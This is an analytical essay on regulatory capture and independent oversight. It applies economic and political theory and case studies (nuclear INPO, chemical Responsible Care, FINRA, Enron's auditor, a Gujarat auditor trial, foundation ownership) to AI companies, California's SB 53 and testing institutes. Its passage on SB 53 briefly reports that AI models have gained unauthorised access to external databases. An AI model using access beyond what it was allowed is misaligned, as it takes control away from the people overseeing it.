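The Tennessee Valley Authority invited outside influence in order to survive, so nobody had to bribe it. A testing institute's trustees would make a similar bargain if they gave an AI company a board seat in return for access to its models.

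### Stigler's economic theory

Selznick described an agency that went looking for allies, whereas Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, started from the industry's side. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do to margarine) or fix prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these because every newcomer will want a share. Stigler says this is why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash, although the quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Voters have little reason to learn the details of such policies, so they seldom stop them.

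Stigler tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to them, and every state limited their weight. He estimated this equation across the states:

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm people) + *c* × (average length of a rail journey) + *d* × (share of roads with a good surface)

He expected *b*, *c* and *d* all to be positive because farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways with long journeys were less threatened by them, and good roads could bear the weight. All three were positive and statistically significant.

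This shows that limits were tighter where railways had more to lose, but not that the railways had any part in setting them. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more convincing evidence of railway influence, because protecting the roads doesn't seem to explain them. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served a single station could carry 14,000.

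Stigler later wrote that researchers should infer a law's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss, quoting the economist Roger Noll, object that almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

### Regulators who think like bankers

Some regulators side with an industry without expecting to gain anything from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) suggests that regulators are more likely to accept arguments from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He calls the result cultural capture.

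Experiments support parts of this. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, researchers gave some people the title of "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but really more or less at random, and other players offered the stars more money. Neither experiment involved regulators, so Kwak relies on anecdotes for the last step. In 2010, staff from the new federal consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the institution's usual regulator, whom he had mistaken for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

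Kwak admits that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he thought he had found an exception in emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs. An official who led work on complex mortgage securities had described defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". A colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives had warned against joining "the Wall Street Elders". The emails are good evidence of sympathy, but they don't show that Goldman had cultivated it. Kwak also concedes that he can't judge whether the broader case would have succeeded in court.

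AI safety researchers, with their personal ties to people at better-paying companies, are obvious candidates for cultural capture.

### Strong capture, weak capture and a checklist

Carpenter and Moss think capture comes in degrees. Capture is strong if a rule's benefits to the public, minus its costs and the value lost because of an industry's influence, are too low to justify having the rule (below zero, in the simplest case), and weak otherwise. Suppose a rule on testing AI models prevents $100 million of harm and costs $40 million each year. If the companies' influence wastes $30 million of the benefit, the public still gains $30 million, so the capture is weak and officials should repair the rule. If it wastes $70 million, the public loses $10 million a year and would be better off without the rule, or with a completely new one.

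Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. They think it is now more common than the kind Stigler mostly worried about, in which rules keep competitors out.

Their standard of proof makes a usable checklist:

1. What policy would serve the public? The answer has to be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. Has the rule, or its enforcement, repeatedly moved away from that policy and towards what the industry wants?
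3. Did the industry act to bring this about, and did it intend to?
4. Did those actions plausibly cause a good part of the change?
5. Is the public still better off than it would be with no rule? (This settles whether the capture is strong or weak.)

An often-quoted letter from 1892 fails this test. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He predicted that the older the railway commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. A leaked memo in which an AI company's lobbyist boasts about friends in government would have the same weakness.

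New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding. They accept that it may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are currently a bigger problem.

### Did AI companies capture California's law?

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A year earlier, the legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies may have killed the tougher bill and got a gentler one instead, but this sequence of events doesn't prove it.

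Anyone alleging capture would first have to argue that compulsory audits would have served the public. One testable version of that claim is that outside auditors would have found serious failures that the companies missed or hid. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that models have since gained unauthorised access to external databases, so there were failures to find. But it also warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, and few people in 2024 had experience auditing a frontier model.

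Whether policy then moved towards the companies depends on what SB 53 is compared with. It requires less of them than the vetoed bill would have, but more than state law did before. One law also can't establish a repeated pattern. New York and Illinois now have similar frameworks, but they aren't independent cases because SB 53 inspired them, according to the Carnegie report.

The companies opposed SB 1047 in public, so their actions are easy to document, but their intent is less clear. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Carpenter and Moss count influence as capture only if an industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, but a company can sincerely believe that a rule it dislikes is bad for everyone.

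The largest gap is in the evidence that the companies caused the veto. Some academics, investors and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, but this can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers. Messages between the companies and the governor's office, or testimony from his staff, might show which arguments mattered. Without such evidence, the accusation is plausible but unproven.

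If the evidence turned up, it would probably show weak capture. SB 53 gives officials incident reports they would not otherwise receive, so the remedy would be to add audits to the law rather than repeal it.

SB 53 also leaves companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise. This could be the best that officials can do, even if it may look like capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of very complex industries can seem to favour those industries while honestly pursuing the public interest, because only the industry has the information the regulators need.

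### What interviews and news reports can show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studies capture across AI policy through interviews with 17 experts about how companies try to influence American rules. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten academic capture, and nine information management. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, and seven mentioned media capture. The experts worried mainly that the US would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. On the whole, they feared corrosive capture more than Stigler's kind.

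Interviews are good for identifying which channels of influence are worth investigating, and an insider may know about a meeting that left no public record. But interviews can't show how often a channel affects decisions. Fifteen of 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, but that count doesn't measure how many decisions it changed, if any. Interviews are also likely to undercount cultural capture, because people who have absorbed an industry's assumptions tend not to notice that they have.

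In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used the literature and media reports to list 27 patterns of corporate capture. They then applied the list to 100 news articles from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. The most common types were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and what they call elusion of law, which covers breaches and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. They conclude that the public should treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency.

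The study is a useful catalogue of tactics that journalists have reported, but much weaker evidence of how common each tactic is. Companies argue about innovation in public, where reporters can quote them, but their private conversations with officials may never be reported. Each case in the count fits a pattern of influence but may not have changed a rule. A company that breaks a privacy law has arguably failed to capture it, unless the regulator then doesn't enforce it.

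Neither design can show causation. Comparing what each side asked for with what the regulator did would help. Kwak gives a rough example from 2003, when a US bank regulator proposed to free national banks from many state laws and received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposal, as did most letters from every category of respondent except one from the banking industry. The regulator made some changes but kept the central policy. Such letters show whose requests an agency turned down, though they don't measure the public interest.

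Someone could do this systematically for AI by listing every change that companies, researchers and campaigners requested to a draft rule. Judges who didn't know who had made each request would then decide whether the final text granted it. Companies' rejected requests would be as informative as the granted ones.

### Counting people who change jobs

Staff moves between regulators and companies are easier to measure than influence. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He thinks such moves encourage regulators to see the industry's representatives as people like themselves, at a different stage of the same career.

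The Carnegie report lists 13 authors and five advisers, and notes that six of them changed jobs during or after the work. Two are now at Coefficient Giving, and one each is at Anthropic, OpenAI, the California Office of Emergency Services (which receives incident reports under SB 53) and another research institute. Two of the 18, or 11%, went to AI companies.

These notes are a good practice that other institutes could copy, but they don't show that anyone shaped the report to please a future employer. The report says that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, neither of which obviously favours AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the author who went to Anthropic, had earlier contributed a chapter to Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. His job change alone is consistent both with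 a company acquiring a critic and with a critic gaining influence inside a company.

A proper measurement would start with everyone who worked on AI policy at a given set of organisations, including those who stayed. It would record where each person went over the next few years, and who moved in the other direction. Kwak's 148 lobbyists are hard to interpret without knowing how many people left the regulators in total.

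The next step would be to compare decisions. If a testing institute assigned models to its evaluators in rotation, a researcher could check whether those who later joined a company had written softer reports about it than their colleagues had. Even a clear difference would have two possible explanations. Some evaluators might go easy on a company because they want a job there, while others might sincerely think its models are safe and be more willing to work there as a result. An evaluator who wants a job might also be unusually tough, to show off their skill. The institute would still have good reason to keep evaluators from testing the models of a company they were applying to.

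### Accusations are cheap

Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish the regulation in question. Opponents of AI regulation make a similar argument. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers rushing to protect people from AI may expose them to capture, which it considers the more enduring danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as one reason not to have a central government regulator. It adds that groups other than AI companies might also capture such a regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press it to block AI that threatens their incomes.

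Fear of capture is reasonable, but if it persuades a legislature to do nothing, a company that wanted no rules gets what a fully captured regulator would have given it. Such companies therefore have an incentive to spread the fear, whether or not it is justified.

Critics of AI companies can be careless too. If a company supports a licensing rule, they may say it wants to shut out smaller rivals, and if it opposes one, they may say it wants to escape oversight. Either claim may be true, but if support and opposition both count as evidence of capture, no evidence could count against it. Critics can avoid this problem by deciding what the public interest requires before they find out which side the companies are on.

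Historians have overturned at least one classic accusation of capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that closer study found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. The stations had little need to apply any, since every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They may be right, but a standard of proof this high would make it look rare even if it were common.

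People who run an institution can guard against capture without meeting the checklist's standard, which is for claims that capture has already happened. An agency can ban gifts without proving that anyone has taken a bribe, and a board deciding whether to accept a company's money needs only a reason to think it might lead to capture.

### Capture by governments and donors

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people said the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. A study that Moss and Carpenter summarise found that the industry had influence, but that voters also pushed the agency to favour it, as did elected politicians, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. A government that badly wants its country's AI companies to succeed could put the same pressure on its testing institute, even if no company lobbied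 for it.

Birhane and colleagues treat governments as partners in capture. They point to officials who own shares in companies they regulate, and to the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Owning the shares is a clear conflict of interest. Von der Leyen's call for deregulation might be a mistake, but politicians are entitled to argue for fewer rules, and her call would count as capture only if companies had brought it about.

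Donors can capture a research group in a similar way, and counting the staff who join AI companies won't reveal it. The Carnegie report's notes show as many people moving to Coefficient Giving, a donor, as to AI companies. The checklist still works if "donor" replaces "industry" and the group's published purpose replaces the public interest. Donors normally choose which studies to fund, but it is capture if a donor's pressure repeatedly changes a group's findings or stops it from asking questions that its purpose requires. A donor whose wealth comes from an AI company has an obvious motive to apply such pressure, as does a client who pays its own auditor, but having a motive doesn't prove capture.

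Letters can supply better evidence. Historians know that the Volker Fund tried to screen Hayek's guests, and that he refused, because the correspondence survived. The hypothetical testing institute could deliberately keep a similar record. It would log every request from a company, official or donor to change a test, delay a report or remove a sentence, along with its answer, and publish the log each year. The log would not include tests that staff never proposed because they guessed that a funder would object. To find some of those, the institute could ask outside researchers each year which tests it should run, and publish its reasons for rejecting any.

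## Can watchdogs paid by industry stay honest?

A testing institute still depends on its funders' money even if it logs every request they make. Many watchdogs are in this position, and some do good work. Who pays seems to matter less than whether a company can choose, dismiss or ignore its watchdog. The nuclear power and chemical industries make a useful comparison because each set up a self-regulator after a disaster, but they ran them very differently.

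### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it through dues and control it. In 2007 all 14 of its directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). On paper, INPO looks as if the industry had captured it from the start.

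INPO inspects every nuclear site every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes inspection teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and about two more writing and reviewing their report.

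INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them all the grades. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and a 5 means a shutdown. When the commission reported, about 40% of sites had a 1, 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Plants with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. Utilities get most of their cover for damage to their own plants from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, so each utility helps to pay for the others' accidents. The insurer's staff can read the grades at INPO's office. No utility has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would soon discuss dropping the utility.

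INPO matches industry salaries, which government agencies often can't, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. But it keeps its grades from the public, which makes INPO harder to check, though it probably also makes plant staff more candid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too trusting and asked whether the industry's money compromises them.

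In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and there is no comparison group because every American nuclear utility joined. Government rules also became stricter after 1979, and the utilities gained experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities most of the credit.

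INPO and the government's inspectors have also missed problems, including corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

### Would peer pressure have been enough?

Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews rather than to federal authority or penalties. The chairman of one large utility said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but knew less about his coal plants.

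The Peach Bottom case, which made INPO's reputation, suggests that federal authority mattered too. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Pennsylvania plant, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years, though INPO's warnings helped prompt the order. The owner then proposed a recovery plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members had also challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

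Both parts of this arrangement were under strain in 2026. In April, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC planned fewer inspections of power plants, and its chair justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That is a poor reason to inspect newcomers less if they haven't joined the body that maintains the culture. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Insurers may persuade others to join, since they use INPO's practices when deciding whom to cover.

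### Responsible Care's velvet glove

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In 1989 its main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could decide by how much, and using less paper in its offices might count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the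 programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme made its members cleaner. The study used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories had been required by law to file since 1987. It covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

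A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so they weighted each by the size of spill that triggers a federal emergency report. A chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as one with a 5,000-pound limit. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release:

expected emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

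King and Lenox counted a plant as dirty if it released more than expected for its size and type. They averaged each company's plant scores, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members were already dirtier than similar companies. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to gain from a better public image. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, who had sped up after the programme began, while members improved no faster than before. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have pointed to a large improvement.

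The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test was weak, because it depends on companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or made the cheap cuts earlier. And the study covered only one programme, so it can't prove that the programme failed because it lacked sanctions.

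The oil spill commission viewed the chemical programme more favourably, citing research that credited its success to pressure from leading companies' executives. Peer pressure also worked among nuclear executives, but other people had graded them. Chemical executives saw only the grades each company gave itself, so a dirty company could avoid embarrassment by giving itself better grades than it deserved.

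By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features". King writes, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, two professors using public data helped bring about a change that ten years of friendly meetings had not produced. They could not have done their analysis without the law on reporting emissions. Showing that the new checks reduced pollution would take another comparison like theirs.

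Voluntary oversight has failed more expensively in banking. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a scheme they could leave at any time. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" and closed it.

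### Brokers who pay their own regulator

American stockbrokers cannot leave their self-regulator so easily. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Demis Hassabis based his proposal for AI. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. It gets no taxpayer money. Most of its income comes from charging the firms based on their revenue, staff and trading, and it also earns fees for monitoring trading on stock exchanges.

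The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, including its fees, and it inspects FINRA's work. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. A public governor may not have a significant business relationship with a broker.

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a worry about "composition drift" on this board, in which the public governors' own interests change until the board cares less about the public. A governor might join the board of an investment company, for example, or hope to. Even a single governor's drift could change the result of a vote. Suppose a board has 12 public governors, ten from industry, and a chief executive who usually sides with industry. The public side wins 12 to 11 when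 everyone attends. If one public governor drifts, it loses 12 to 11, although the board still has a public majority on paper.

It is hard to test from outside whether FINRA's public governors drift toward industry, because FINRA doesn't normally publish how individual governors vote. Yearly checks on governors' interests would help, as would a ban on taking industry jobs for a few years after leaving. A larger public majority would make each governor's drift matter less.

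FINRA's record doesn't settle whether industry funding compromises a regulator. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm and missed the largest known investment fraud. But the SEC, which Congress funds, also missed it, despite detailed warnings. Brokers at least can't choose which regulator they pay, whereas companies in some other industries have been allowed to choose who evaluates them.

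### When the client picks the judge

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for these ratings until the 1970s, when bond issuers began paying instead. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into new securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A few banks provided much of the agencies' business, so an agency that was strict about one deal could lose many more.

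Some of the bad ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But two studies found patterns that this mistake doesn't easily explain, which suggests that the fees mattered too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises both. In the first, the team that monitored existing ratings at one agency judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

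The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had the same problem with Enron, an energy company that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Early in 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen soon stopped one of its accounting experts from advising on Enron after Enron complained that he was too strict.

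Enron went bankrupt that December. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose that an auditor expects to earn $500,000 in future fees from a client, and a bad report would create a 40% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor, on average,

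0.40 × $500,000 = $200,000.

If the auditor writes a false report instead, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out. For an auditor who cares only about money, lying pays unless the penalty is large enough to make

0.10 × penalty > $200,000,

so the penalty must exceed $2 million. That is four times what the client is worth, and a small audit firm may not have it. Andersen lost far more than that, but the threat to the whole firm may not have meant much to a partner whose career depended on one client and who thought discovery unlikely.

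More checking reduces the penalty needed to deter lying. If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty above $400,000 would be enough. Random assignment also reduces the penalty needed. If a regulator picks the auditor at random and sets the fee, the client can't dismiss the auditor over an unfavorable report or reward it for a favorable one. Honesty then no longer costs the auditor $200,000, so even a small penalty makes lying unprofitable.

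The client can still offer a bribe. If it offers $300,000 for a clean report, the auditor gives up that much by being honest, and the penalty has to exceed $3 million to deter the auditor from accepting.

| Arrangement | Cost of honesty | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | $200,000 | 10% | $2 million |
| Client chooses, with more checks | $200,000 | 50% | $400,000 |
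| Random assignment | $0 | 10% | $0 |
| Random assignment and a $300,000 bribe | $300,000 | 10% | $3 million |
| Random assignment, a bribe and more checks | $300,000 | 50% | $600,000 |

Random assignment therefore works best alongside frequent checks. Bribery is at least a crime that both sides have to hide, whereas a client that chooses its own auditor can legally dismiss a strict one without giving a reason.

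### The fee that companies can't withhold

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms and can fine them or stop them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, of whom only two may be accountants. (Fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board can't enrich itself by punishing people.)

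The Act funds the board through a compulsory fee on public companies, roughly in proportion to their stock market value. A similar fee supports the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules and had previously relied on voluntary contributions and sales of its publications. Companies still supply the money, but none can reduce its bill by complaining about an inspection or a new rule. If a company doesn't pay the oversight board's fee, its auditor is not allowed to approve its accounts.

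International accounting standards went through a similar change, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The accounting profession's own bodies began writing them in 1973, but the SEC refused to recognise them until the rule-makers became independent. In 2001 the rule-makers became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Gadinis says that accounting solved the problem of credible standards. Perhaps it did, but independent standards are little use if the person who checks compliance is afraid of losing the client. Enron's auditor was supposed to be applying American rules, which full-time rule-makers with no other employers had been writing since 1973.

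Sarbanes-Oxley only partly dealt with that fear. Inspections raise the chance that somebody will catch a bad audit. The law also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, requires a new partner to take charge of the audit every five years, and has independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

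A secure fee doesn't protect the oversight board from politicians, either. The SEC approves the board's budget and can dismiss its members. It forced out the chair in both 2021 and 2025, after the presidency changed parties. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, though that part never became law.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

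Random assignment of auditors has been properly tested in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

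Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a trial in 473 plants around two large cities. They assigned about half of the plants at random to a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
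- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported that 7% of readings broke the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the law.

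The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the client hadn't hired them. So the different incentives changed how the same firms reported, and the trial didn't simply attract more honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator was much more likely to act on an honest audit when it showed extreme pollution. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time. For readings less than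 one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

The estimated effect on pollution is less reliable than the estimated effect on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

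The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors and the people checking them might have got to know one another and begun to collude. The researchers funded the central pool, but a permanent scheme would have to collect the money from the plants, and in a typical year about three in ten plants already broke the rules by filing no audit report.

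Sarbanes-Oxley shows how a government could fill such a pool. Congress came close to combining compulsory fees with assigned judges in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

Auditors are harder to assign at random to large companies than to boiler smoke tests, because an auditor may need a year just to understand a large company's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such audits. An auditor could stay for five years and still have little reason to please the client if the client had no say in the auditor's next assignment.

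## Can legal structure hold an organisation to its mission?

An honest auditor can show that a company has broken its own safety rules, but someone with power over the company still has to act. Founders who doubt that later managers and investors will do so try to write their purpose into the company's legal structure. Whether this works depends mainly on who can enforce the purpose and who can remove it.

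### The main legal tools

A corporation's charter sets out its purpose and basic rules. The state attorney general can sue to enforce an American nonprofit's purpose, but its donors and the people it is supposed to help usually can't. The board can normally amend the charter, although the attorney general may object if the board tries to move charitable money to a different use.

A business can become a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An ordinary majority of shareholders can turn the company back into a conventional one unless the charter demands more. The law professor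 Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate the difference in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors had to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations against the price, but nobody outside the company could have made them refuse.

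A purpose trust holds property for an aim instead of for named people. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family put all its voting shares, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust. Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust document has to name somebody who can. The document, which is often private, also determines who can change or end the trust.

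Special voting shares separate control from ownership. Suppose a nonprofit owns 51 of a company's 100 shares. If the company sells ten new shares to investors, the nonprofit's stake falls to 46% and it loses its majority. Michael Dorff, a law professor quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, preferred to give the nonprofit its own class of shares with the right to elect most of the board, however many other shares exist. The holder enforces this right by voting, and the company normally can't abolish it without the holder's consent. So anyone who wants to change the company's purpose has a reason to influence who controls the holder.

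Foundation ownership is common in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners and enforces the purpose as the controlling shareholder. A public authority supervises the foundation and must approve changes to its charter. That authority can be flexible, and in 2007 it let the Carlsberg Foundation hold a smaller share of the brewery's capital, provided the foundation kept a majority of the votes.

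Founders can reinforce any of these tools by making them hard to amend, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or the consent of a separate body. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with 34% of the votes can block a change. But a board may be able to move the business outside a protected charter without amending it, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed in 2024.

### Danish companies that belong to foundations

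Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have produced the best evidence on whether such arrangements last. They found that about 60% of Danish foundation-owned companies survived for forty years, compared with about 10% of other companies. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and changed managers less often, and their profits were broadly similar.

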